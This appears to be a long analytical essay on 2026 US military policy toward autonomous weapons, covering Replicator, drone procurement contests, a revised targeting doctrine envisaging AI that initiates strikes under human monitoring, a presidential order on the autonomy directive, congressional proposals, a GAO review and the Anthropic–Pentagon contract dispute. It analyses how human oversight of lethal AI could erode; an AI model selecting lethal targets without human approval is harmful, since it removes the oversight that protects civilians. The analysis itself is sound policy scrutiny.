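People who worked on Replicator disagree about why it fell short. Some told The Washington Times that the Pentagon's contracting was too slow for a two-year deadline. Others blamed DIU for favouring newcomers whose products were still prototypes. One former official said the Trump administration treated the programme as a low priority because it came from the Biden years, and another said the services bought less during the change of government. Bad luck, including wildfires in California, may also have contributed.

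The complaint about prototypes counts somewhat against the supplier-push explanation. The Switchblade 600 was already in use in Ukraine, and Kumar cited it as a product that was ready to scale up. Some of the newer companies had won awards with products they couldn't yet deliver in large numbers. These companies may have had ambitious ideas about autonomy, but their weapons couldn't reduce soldiers' control over lethal force until the military received them.

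### Who approved the strikes?

Three months into Replicator, Bajak (2023) reported in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that observers expected it to force decisions about which AI was trustworthy enough to use in weapons. He found little dispute among scientists, industry experts and Pentagon officials that the US would have fully autonomous lethal weapons within a few years. Officials insisted that people would always be in control, but outside experts expected faster computers and communication between machines to reduce people to supervisors, especially if the military used drones in swarms.

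The first part of that forecast has not visibly come true through Replicator. The munitions it is known to have delivered were existing types. In August 2025, at the end of the two years, Kumar still spoke of the need to "work through the autonomy policy directive" and decide where human judgment belonged. She thought this, along with testing and fielding, would take longer than the technology. The White House ordered an update of the directive in June 2026, but by then Replicator no longer existed under that name.

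Allen described a more gradual change. In Ukraine, very skilled pilots steer small drones into the weak points of tanks. He expected that within about two years a cheap chip would let a drone find the tank's track by itself almost every time. He added that US policy would still require human judgment over the use of force, and that current AI performs poorly in situations unlike its training data. He thought "the decision to send something off to kill a tank" becomes more important as machines take over the rest. He was describing terminal guidance, in which a person still chooses the target. But if "a tank" means any tank in a valley instead of the one on the operator's screen, the drone would be searching an area and choosing the target itself.

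No Replicator weapon is publicly known to have gone through the autonomy directive's senior review. In 2023 a Pentagon spokeswoman would not tell Bajak whether any weapon was under review. Replicator bought Switchblades and reconnaissance drones, which may not have required one. The Pentagon might also have reviewed weapons in secret, or interpreted "semi-autonomous" broadly enough that no review was required. These possibilities have very different implications for human control, and the Pentagon could say publicly which is true without revealing how any weapon works.

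Replicator greatly increased the number of vendors in a short time, but the public evidence does not show a corresponding drop in human control over the weapons it delivered. This is only modest evidence against the supplier-push explanation, because the operating modes of several systems are unknown and there is no similar force without Replicator to compare against.

### From Replicator to a much larger buyer

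In November 2025 the Pentagon told The Washington Times that all of Replicator's work had moved from DIU to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) under Special Operations Command. It denied that Replicator had been a model for its procurement reforms and called the programme an example of how the department used to "go around the existing system". Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of Indo-Pacific Command, spoke more favourably of the programme in December, saying "It's alive" in remarks that Breaking Defense reported under that title. His forces were testing the systems in simulations and live exercises. DAWG was also working on larger one-way attack drones, which fly into their targets and can cover the distances of the Pacific.

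DAWG had a budget of $225.9 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to *The Pentagon's $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare*, an opinion article in Defense One. The administration then asked for $54.6 billion for 2027, about 240 times as much and more than investors put into defence technology in 2025.

Only about $1 billion of the request was in the ordinary defence budget. The rest depended on a reconciliation bill, a budget bill that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. Defense One described the bill's prospects as uncertain. Congress had used reconciliation in 2025 to set aside $2.5 billion for small drones and give DAWG what the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee called "significant funding". If Congress approved the new money this way, DAWG would have up to five years to commit it, so it could wait for better software instead of rushing to buy what was available.

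One of these weapons is LUCAS, a cheap American drone that engineers copied from Iran's Shahed. US forces first used it in combat in the war with Iran in early 2026. The Pentagon has since chosen Shield AI to add its Hivemind software, which acts as an AI pilot. Depending on how the military sets it up, software like this could avoid air defences, coordinate several drones or help choose targets. The first two uses would not much change human control over the choice of target.

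DAWG has also been testing what the Pentagon's acting comptroller, Jules Hurst, called "orchestration tools for autonomy", and in 2026 the Pentagon opened a prize challenge for software that commands drone swarms. How much of the targeting is left to such software depends on how the operator words the order. "Watch this bay" authorises no attack. "Sink these three ships" leaves the choice of targets with a person, while "sink any landing ship that enters the bay before dawn" leaves the software to determine which ships qualify.

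Defense One reports growing anxiety in Congress that the autonomy directive can't handle so many weapons, and claims that having a human in the loop for thousands of systems is a "mathematical impossibility". That is true if one operator has to approve targets during an attack. If 1,000 drones each present a possible target every two minutes, the operator has 0.12 seconds for each decision. But planners could choose 1,000 fixed targets over several days and give each drone one set of coordinates. People would then have chosen every target, though they might be unable to change a choice if the target moved or civilians arrived. The size of the force makes approval during the attack very difficult, and how much control remains depends on what people decide before launch.

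### What the contests score

The Pentagon now chooses drones through competition. Its Drone Dominance programme buys small one-way attack drones, and its manager, Travis Metz, is a former venture capitalist. He told a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing (*To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base*, 2026) that the Pentagon was "no longer buying based on paper requirements". It had invited 25 vendors to Fort Benning, where soldiers and other operators tested and scored their drones. The winners would share orders for 30,000 drones. Three more rounds would follow at six-month intervals, with larger orders, lower prices and harder tests, and the whole programme would spend $1.1 billion over 18 months.

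Metz said that the operators would score the drones on "ease of use and lethality". Scoring ease of use should favor terminal guidance, which would let a soldier without an elite pilot's skill hit a moving vehicle. It doesn't necessarily favor software that chooses the target, because there is little to gain from handing over that choice if each operator flies one drone at one visible target. A drone that searched by itself would have an advantage in a harder test, such as one that jammed the radio link or gave one operator ten targets at once.

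The score also depends on what else is on the test range. Suppose ten target vehicles share the range with some buses. Drone A waits for its operator's approval, destroys seven targets and hits no buses. Drone B selects its own targets, destroys nine of the ten target vehicles and hits two buses. If the judges count only targets destroyed, B wins by nine to seven. If they subtract *p* points for each bus hit, B scores 9 − 2*p*, so A wins whenever *p* is more than one. If there are no buses on the range, the judges will not learn that B is more dangerous to buses than A.

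Buying drones without written requirements removes one place where a military could insist on human approval. The Pentagon could still require approval in the contest's entry rules or in the contract. But a vendor's influence is harder to trace, because the evidence of what the military wanted is the winning drone, and there is no earlier requirement to compare with a later one.

Project Agincourt extends this approach to autonomous systems generally. Hegseth created it in a memorandum dated 30 September 2026 to prepare the new Autonomous Warfare Command. The National Law Review describes a small Pentagon office that will recommend how to divide money among the services, work with them on their requirements and test a new way of buying. The services will still do most of the purchasing. Owen West, a former Marine and Goldman Sachs energy trader, leads the project with Max Strasiser, a Navy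 SEAL who has developed uncrewed systems.

In a 19 October letter quoted by MeriTalk, the two men wrote, "Competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale, and which are cut." They also promised to let regional commanders choose their own mix of systems, because the Pacific and Europe present different problems. Neither the passages that MeriTalk reports nor Metz's opening statement to the Senate lists human control as something to score. The autonomy directive still applies to the winning systems, but it sets only a minimum, and vendors get no extra points for exceeding it.

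Combat is a demanding test of whether a drone flies, survives jamming and explodes, but a poorer test of whether it chose the right target. The force that launched it can often count the vehicles it hit, but may never learn who was inside them, particularly after the radio link drops. The force might also record a drone as a miss when it turned back because its operator had doubts.

Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports the timetable West and Strasiser issued for the command on 30 November. They gave themselves until 4 December to send guidance to the forces and direct the services to create careers in robotics. They were to consult Congress about the command's powers by 31 December and nominate its first commander by 7 January 2027. The command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. Its approved mission is to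 work with industry to build cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers, "while winning the cost exchange", which roughly means destroying things that cost the enemy more than the drones cost the US.

The president can create such a command, but its commander needs the Senate's approval, and some of the buying powers that Hegseth wants may need a new law. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a similar command in its defence bill for 2027. That command would have its own budget, career fields and authority to conduct operational tests. The testing authority could help human control if the testers looked for mistaken attacks, but it would also let a command whose purpose is to spread autonomous systems judge whether they are ready.

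The Army didn't wait for the command. On 1 October, the day after Hegseth's memorandum, its acting secretary ordered new autonomous units and faster fielding of several kinds of equipment by fiscal 2028, including "autonomous fires". The phrase could cover anything from a driverless rocket launcher that soldiers aim to a weapon that finds its own targets. Because the order came from the Army's leaders, it is better evidence of demand from the state than of pressure from suppliers, though those leaders presumably had a good idea of what companies could sell them.

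### Restraint or unreliable products?

A supporter of the supplier-push explanation could reply that Replicator proves little because vendors had not yet built autonomy that worked. On this view, people stayed involved because the products were unreliable, and competition will reduce human control once the products improve. Defense One gives this some support, reporting that Replicator's drones had persistent technical problems and fitted poorly with existing command systems, and that the programme failed to get software able to direct large mixed swarms. Kumar and Allen were more positive about the software but also described it as unfinished.

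The reply is partly right. Replicator can't show that the US would have kept people in charge of reliable autonomous weapons, because the US probably never had many to choose from. This makes Replicator weaker evidence against the claim that suppliers push militaries toward less human control.

But unreliable software keeps people involved only if someone refuses to depend on it. A commander may refuse because they don't want to waste a drone, or the military may refuse because of the autonomy directive, which requires realistic testing. A less careful military could have sent the same drones to search for targets and accepted the mistakes. Restraint and unreliability therefore both helped keep people involved. Allen also linked unreliability to human involvement, arguing that AI's weakness in unfamiliar situations would make human judgment more important.

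The reply also leaves out who wanted the autonomy. Hicks and Indo-Pacific Command wanted large numbers of autonomous systems before they had picked any vendors, and Replicator's staff asked for swarm software once they saw that commanders couldn't use the drones without it. The later programmes began similarly. The administration requested the $54.6 billion, and Hegseth ordered the new command. Vendors have had more room to influence the details, especially in software, where they propose how operators and machines should share the work.

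LUCAS provides a test of the two explanations for why people stayed involved. If unreliability was the main reason, operators should hand over more decisions as Hivemind proves reliable in tests. If restraint mattered more, a person should keep choosing each target even after the software can do it well.

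## Who asked for the 2026 changes in US targeting doctrine and weapons policy?

Replicator changed what the Pentagon bought, but not the rules for using it. Officials began to change those rules in 2026, when the Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine in April and President Trump ordered an update of the autonomy directive in June. The supplier-push explanation is partly a claim about doctrine, so these changes test it more directly than any purchase does.

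### A new chapter in the targeting doctrine

The Pentagon did not announce the April revision of its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how US forces decide what to fire at. Bloomberg News disclosed the revision in June. The document is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not released it, so outsiders know the new wording only from Bloomberg's quotations. The only edition the public can read dates from 2018.

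The revision includes a new chapter on the future of targeting. The chapter envisages a move from current "human in the loop" systems, in which a person initiates actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of future war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

If AI initiated actions, a person would be on the loop, able to stop a strike, instead of in the loop, where each strike needs their approval. The difference matters most when that person is too busy to respond. Suppose software proposes 100 strikes in an hour, five of them on the wrong target, and an officer has time to examine 40. If the errors are evenly spread and she catches every one she examines, requiring her approval means that 38 correct strikes and no mistaken ones go ahead. If strikes go ahead unless she stops them,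 95 correct strikes and three mistaken ones do. A commander in a hurry might want the second arrangement even if no vendor encouraged it.

The quoted words could also describe something milder. An "action" in targeting might be sending a drone for a closer look at a suspected missile launcher, with an officer able to call it back. The phrase about completely autonomous systems is harder to read that way, but it is qualified by "may" and appears in a chapter about the future that doesn't authorise any particular weapon.

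They also caution that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and requires clear ethical guidelines, but the doctrine doesn't supply them. In an appendix on earlier attempts to automate targeting, they warn that automation is no replacement for human thinking. Under the doctrine, commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of strikes.

The revision also adds material on reducing civilian harm. It came weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, that killed an estimated 120 children. The drafters expect AI to help corroborate information by comparing data from several sources. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg they hoped for automatic checks against public sites such as Google Maps. Such a check could warn an officer that a building is a school and still leave the decision to her,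 so more AI in targeting doesn't always mean less human control.

Asked about the revision, a Pentagon official said a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This doesn't contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing the present and the chapter is about the future. The official didn't define a critical operational decision, which makes the statement less reassuring. Just Security interprets current policy as not authorising any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but notes that the Pentagon has never directly said it isn't deploying one.

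### Where did the doctrine come from?

The Joint Staff attributed the changes to a "comprehensive, multi-year process" that drew on exercises, wargames and an assessment of future threats. If so, the work began well before Hegseth's January 2026 memo on AI, and perhaps before Trump returned to office. But the previous edition came out in September 2024, so the drafters could have added the AI chapter late in a routine revision. It isn't clear whether they drew on the war in Iran.

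The Joint Staff's statement doesn't mention vendors, but they could still have influenced the doctrine through the exercises and wargames, because officers who practise with a company's targeting software learn what it makes possible. In March 2026, a month before the Pentagon approved the doctrine, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg made Palantir's Maven Smart System a formal programme of record, which secures its place in the Pentagon's long-term plans, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The timing means little if the revision took years, but Maven, which offers fast targeting, had been in use for much of that period.

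The wording points more clearly to the military itself as the source of the changes. The Air Force's 2009 plan predicted the same move away from a human "in the loop", for much the same reasons, before Anduril and Shield AI existed. The drafters of the 2026 changes could have taken the idea from their own service's earlier documents.

The Pentagon's phrase "network of AI agents" may also have come from industry. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, announced the network on the day Bloomberg published its report. He said that it would give commanders better information faster, and that human judgment would stay at the centre of every targeting decision. Scale AI, a vendor, has promoted "agentic warfare", in which AI agents work alongside staff officers and propose courses of action. The similar wording is weak evidence that the phrase came from Scale AI, because by 2026 nearly everyone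 in the software business was talking about agents.

### The order to update the autonomy directive

Trump signed the order on 5 June 2026 as part of National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). It gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and requires annual reviews after that. The update must account for the "rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems" and ensure that the Pentagon adopts AI deliberately and with respect for the chain of command. The order contains no instruction to reduce human judgment or to preserve the existing standard.

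Elsewhere, NSPM-11 requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A person supervising a system can do both without approving its actions beforehand, so supervision would be enough if the Pentagon applied this definition to weapons. But the definition covers all kinds of AI, including logistics software, and doesn't settle how much human control weapons require.

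The deadline was 3 September. No updated text appears to have become public by 4 December, and the latest version the U.S. Department of Defense is known to have released is from January 2023. The department may have missed the deadline, or may have issued an update without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. NSPM-11 also calls for a classified annex. It is therefore unknown what changed, if anything.

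Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth during the summer to ask what the Pentagon was considering. He had received no reply when he spoke to NOTUS for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A defence official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The 2023 text doesn't support this, since it allows autonomous weapons after senior review. Officials who believe the directive already requires a person in the loop may not notice if an update further reduces human control.

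Outsiders have proposed or predicted very different changes. CSIS wants the directive to cover software that chooses targets and assigns weapons to them. For example, a targeting program might pick 200 vehicles and send one drone to each. Each drone would look like an ordinary guided weapon because it only flies to its assigned target, but no person would have chosen the targets. CSIS would count the program as an autonomous weapon system. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) says the update may instead loosen the rules for non-lethal or lower-risk systems and keep a person in the loop for lethal ones. That requirement for lethal systems would be stricter than the 2023 text.

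| Possible change to the directive | Effect | Who has suggested it, or would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Count targeting software as a weapon system | More products need senior review | CSIS |
| Say how tightly bounded a "specific target group" must be | Fewer area-search drones could pass as semi-autonomous | Just Security |
| Let "any armoured vehicle" count as a specific target group | Area-search drones could avoid senior review | Their makers would gain |
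| Loosen the rules for non-lethal or lower-risk systems | Little direct effect on lethal force | Small Wars Journal expects it |

If the update makes the third change, vendors of area-search drones will deserve more suspicion than they do now. But commanders who want to use such drones quickly would also benefit, so the text alone wouldn't prove who asked for it.

### Who benefits from the presidential order?

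NSPM-11 calls for "deep, proactive partnerships with industry" and tells agencies to make the most advanced commercial models available without delay. These policies strongly favor vendors' sales, but the reasons it gives are mainly about the government's own problems. It says that earlier administrations slowed adoption with bureaucracy, and that competitors are using autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight".

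Other parts of the order reduce vendors' power. It cites "dangerous dependencies on single vendors", requires procurement rules that quickly bring in models from several companies, and bars any company from keeping the ability to switch off a system that troops depend on. It also requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. A government that only did what vendors wanted would probably not have written these clauses. The government is using competition to get what it wants, which fits the state-demand explanation, although competition is still part of the mechanism.

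The yearly review may matter more in the long run. CSIS notes that the directive has never before had a fixed revision cycle tied to changing technology. Companies build most of that technology, so their latest products will help determine what the reviewers have to consider each year. This will happen even if vendors don't lobby, though the review also gives them a regular occasion to lobby. The reviews could equally lead to tighter rules if new systems prove unreliable.

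NSPM-11 also creates a reserve of AI experts from outside government. Many of them will presumably work for AI companies, and Small Wars Journal expects conflicts over intellectual property. Vendors could use the reserve to influence later policy, but they couldn't have used it to influence NSPM-11 because the reserve didn't exist yet.

Existing appointments are more relevant. The deputy secretary signed the 2023 directive, and Feinberg, who has a background in private equity, now has that job. The Pentagon's policy office is responsible for the directive, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sits on the Defense Policy Board. Either man could have pressed for looser rules, but the published order doesn't show that either did, and the drafting records aren't public.

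Hegseth has continued to push for speed in the meantime. On 28 September he signed a memo on counter-drone weapons, described in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Lawyers should finish reviewing such weapons within ten days of getting the information they need, and any official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force. The memo affects how carefully the military checks these weapons but doesn't change the rules for operating them or who decides to fire. Its stated purpose is to let commanders act quickly against drone threats.

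### What the Senate committee wrote

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence authorisation bill on 10 June, five days after Trump signed NSPM-11. The draft would put the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" and its review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A future defence secretary could then not drop either by rewriting the directive.

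The committee also tried to say what the standard requires. Systems would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise them;
- include a way to intervene or end an engagement;
- have fail-safes that let a person take manual control;
- give controllers adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target;
- comply with the law of armed conflict, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy.

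Investigators could use the records to find out why a weapon selected a particular vehicle, which is often impossible now if the drone has exploded. The committee would also set up a database of failures and near misses.

The bill's effect depends largely on how the Pentagon interprets the clause on intervention when the enemy is jamming. An operator can't stop a drone that has lost its radio link. Requiring a working way to intervene throughout the attack would therefore rule out most area searches without a link, which are among the main reasons for buying autonomous weapons. Those searches could go ahead if the control had to work only while the link lasts. The listed requirements also set no minimum time for each decision and no limit on the number of weapons per operator. NOTUS makes a similar criticism, that the bill doesn't specify what human judgment would involve.

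The committee's draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technologies, and the Arms Control Association concludes that it largely endorses the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons. The draft's only categorical ban on AI covers the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had also proposed banning the use of AI to target nuclear weapons, but the committee left that out.

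The Pentagon's operational testing office would be legally required to check that the weapons work against an adversary that adapts. But this year's budget request would cut its funding by two thirds, which could leave too few testers for the requirement to have much effect.

The origins of these provisions are easier to trace than those of the doctrine. Jack Reed and Chris Coons, two senior Democrats on military matters, introduced a bill on 8 June, and the Republican majority accepted most of its language two days later. The committee also took large parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. A vendor would probably like the instruction to maximise use but dislike the record-keeping, so the text doesn't look as if it was written to suit vendors. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he wasn't very worried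 about the update, but thought Congress could make a difference by writing into law that human decisions are central.

The bill has not become law. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The full Senate never took up the committee's version because Democrats objected to the level of spending and to the conflict with Iran (Legal 500, 2026, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*). Staff still began to reconcile the two texts in September. Negotiations were continuing on 28 November (Huber, 2026, *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who’s Checking the Strategy?*). Legal 500 thinks a final law is likely, with no floor votes before December. If the negotiators drop the provisions on autonomy, Democrats could bring them back after they take control of both chambers in January.

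The committee's proposed autonomous systems command would also develop doctrine, so an organisation whose purpose is to spread such systems would help write the guidance on using them. That could weaken human control even if no company took part. The Pentagon may not wait for Congress. In the November memo about the new command that Vincent obtained, Pentagon planners wrote that without new legislation Hegseth could "delegate available authorities as necessary".

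### Ten projects out of 300

The Pentagon does not always follow its own principles for responsible AI, according to a review published on 14 October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, a story from NPR, describes the findings. The six principles come from a 2021 memo and mainly concern oversight, verification, monitoring and cooperation with allies. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that a memo is weaker than a formal instruction.

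GAO surveyed ten officials, each involved in a different AI project. Some projects identify targets automatically, while others process surveillance or help with tactical decisions.

| What GAO found | Number |
|---|---|
| Officials whose teams had identified risks in operational use | 6 of 10 |
| Officials who said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets | 4 of 10 |
| Officials who didn't know whether monitoring would continue after deployment | 3 of 10 |
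| Filled posts in the division responsible for responsible AI, as of February 2026 | 3 of 10 |

GAO surveyed ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, or about 3%, and found that four had requirements out of line with the tenets. If GAO picked the ten at random, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all projects with this problem is about 12% to 74%. If it picked them for some other reason, such as their importance, even that range doesn't apply. The survey therefore doesn't show how common the problem is.

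Some of the answers are also less alarming than they look. An official's not knowing whether monitoring will continue doesn't mean that it will stop, and several projects were at an early stage. Most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. But the officials were describing their own projects, so they had a reason to present them favorably.

The staffing figure is more reliable because it covers every authorised post, not just a sample. GAO reported that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the vacancies. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to address the shortage and clarify who oversees what, but had not carried them out by 22 October.

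These findings don't directly measure human control over lethal force, since a surveillance project can violate the tenets without anyone firing a weapon. They also come from a single survey, which can't show a trend or whether the push for speed in 2026 made compliance worse. They do help show who is responsible. The government approves its own requirements, and a vendor has little commercial reason to provide monitoring that those requirements don't include. Vendors may have influenced some of the requirements, but the officials themselves suggested that they needed better access to people who know the guidelines.

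### Could vendors have shaped what officials believe?

The state-demand explanation relies heavily on the reasons officials give, mainly the speed of war and the progress of adversaries. If vendors persuaded officials to believe those reasons, the reasons would be evidence for the supplier-push explanation instead.

Officials have discussed the need for speed at events with vendors, and companies that sell AI benefit when officials worry about being too slow. Hegseth gave his January speech at SpaceX, where he called military AI a race for the foreseeable future. Stanley, on a conference panel that included the chief executive of an AI company, said it was "absolutely terrifying how far we have to go", according to AFCEA. He also praised industry's help in delivering AI tools.

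Claims about adversaries can also become stronger as people repeat them. In one paper, CSIS first writes that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, although Russia has come closest with its V2U. It later writes that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems" and that the US can't learn as fast by deliberating. An official who remembered only the second statement would feel more urgency than the first one justifies. CSIS isn't a vendor, so vendors aren't the only source of this kind of exaggeration. However, officials may know from secret intelligence that the stronger claim is true.

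The case for faster decisions is stronger for some targets than for others. A ship's crew has seconds to respond to an incoming missile, but joint targeting also covers buildings, bridges and other fixed targets. The US struck the school in Minab, which was beside a naval base, by mistake, reportedly because of outdated data that faster decisions would not have corrected. If the drafters based a general case for speed on examples such as missile defence, vendors of faster targeting systems may have helped the idea spread. But officers have wanted faster targeting for decades and could easily have overgeneralised without the vendors' influence.

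Officials were already worried about machine-speed decisions and about China before most of the startups had anything to sell, which is evidence against the idea that today's vendors created these beliefs. It doesn't rule out influence by the established contractors, but the startups were selling to officials who already agreed with much of what they had to say.

People with no product to sell are also asking for change. In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee complained in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* about the "slow and incomplete application of lessons from modern battlefields" to training and doctrine. Republican Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that any policy has to take account of what adversaries are doing. Andrew Mapes, an official in the Pentagon's AI office, welcomed the office's move under the research and engineering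 chief because it could now work "much more quickly", according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026*.

AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, said he could imagine a future in which AI determines what to hit. He added that people must first be confident it will deliver violence "only where we intend it". Meanwhile Anthropic, one of the Pentagon's main AI suppliers, was asking that a person make the final decision to use force. At least in this case, an officer was more open to AI choosing targets than a vendor was.

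More evidence of meetings and shared platforms wouldn't settle whether vendors shaped the doctrine, because vendors and drafters meet all the time. Finding the doctrine's key sentence in an earlier vendor paper would be much stronger evidence than a long list of meetings. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a researcher starts with even odds that vendors had influence. She expects to find contacts between vendors and drafters in 95% of cases with influence and 80% of cases without it, so finding a contact raises her estimate only from 50% to about 54%. She expects to find the key sentence in an earlier vendor paper in 20% of cases with influence and 1% of cases without it, so finding it would raise her estimate from 50% to about 95%.

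The Pentagon could supply that evidence by releasing the drafts of the targeting doctrine and the comments on them, which it presumably keeps. It has released earlier editions of the doctrine, sometimes after requests under the Freedom of Information Act. The drafts and comments would show when the sentence about AI initiating actions first appeared and who proposed it. If the sentence was in a draft before the drafters had seen any vendor's system initiate actions, that would strongly support the state-demand explanation. If it appeared soon after an exercise with a company's software, the next step would be to read the exercise records.

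## What happened when a supplier insisted on human control?

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its AI model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then excluded the company from its supply chain, and Anthropic sued. The Pentagon hasn't released the drafts of its targeting doctrine, but two lawsuits have made public what its officials and Anthropic told each other about autonomous weapons. The case is a useful test of whether commercial competition reduces human control, because the Pentagon wanted to remove a limit on autonomy that its vendor wanted to keep.

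### The terms in dispute

Judge Rita Lin set out the history, most of it undisputed, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. That July the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

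Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. They also allowed weapons development, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). But they always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic relied on the contract to enforce these limits, because it couldn't see how the Pentagon was using Claude.

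In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every Pentagon contract for AI services, so Anthropic's rivals faced the same demand.

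| | Anthropic's terms | The clause Hegseth ordered for all AI vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations | Allowed | Allowed if lawful |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Prohibited | Allowed if lawful |
| Lethal autonomous warfare | Prohibited | Allowed if lawful |
| Who can tighten or loosen the limits | Anthropic and the Pentagon, by agreement | Congress, the courts and the Pentagon itself |

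Autonomous weapons are legal in the US, so the Pentagon's clause leaves human control over them mostly to the autonomy directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite. Anthropic's prohibition would have stayed in force even if the Pentagon changed its own policy. Depending on how the contract defined "lethal autonomous warfare," the ban could have covered even weapons with a human on the loop, which the directive counts as autonomous.

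### What each side argued

Anthropic's main argument about weapons was reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, from December 2025 to March 2026. Amodei wrote that the company's proposals came from knowing its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that it wasn't second-guessing how the Pentagon runs operations. In a public statement on 26 February, he said some uses were beyond what "today's technology can safely and reliably do". He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

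An objection based on reliability should weaken as models improve, but Anthropic also objected on moral grounds. It said that giving up limits it considered essential would "contradict our deeply held values". It argued against surveillance partly because AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address, a problem that better models would make worse.

The Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It objected to a company having any say. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Michael wrote in a memo that Anthropic had asked for a role in approving operations and that its terms "would constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law".

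Michael later explained that last claim by saying that, at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had told officials they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. The Pentagon had reason to dislike this offer, since an officer in the middle of an attack could hardly wait for a company's answer. But the offer was to relax a prohibition, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations.

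The Pentagon also worried about a comment an Anthropic executive made to another vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to RedState, news reports that Anthropic put in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

Much of this argument was about who sets the limits. A general could want a person to approve every strike and still refuse to let a software company require it. A company could also win the right to set limits and then set very loose ones.

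### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government doesn't dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

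Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. In letters dated 3 March, he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, the first time an American company had received that designation, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

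### Two statutes, two results

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The California case concerned a statute about the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March, and on 27 August ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violated the First Amendment, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the legal definition of a supply chain risk. The company could not alter or shut down a model already running on the Pentagon's systems, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose any AI vendor it liked.

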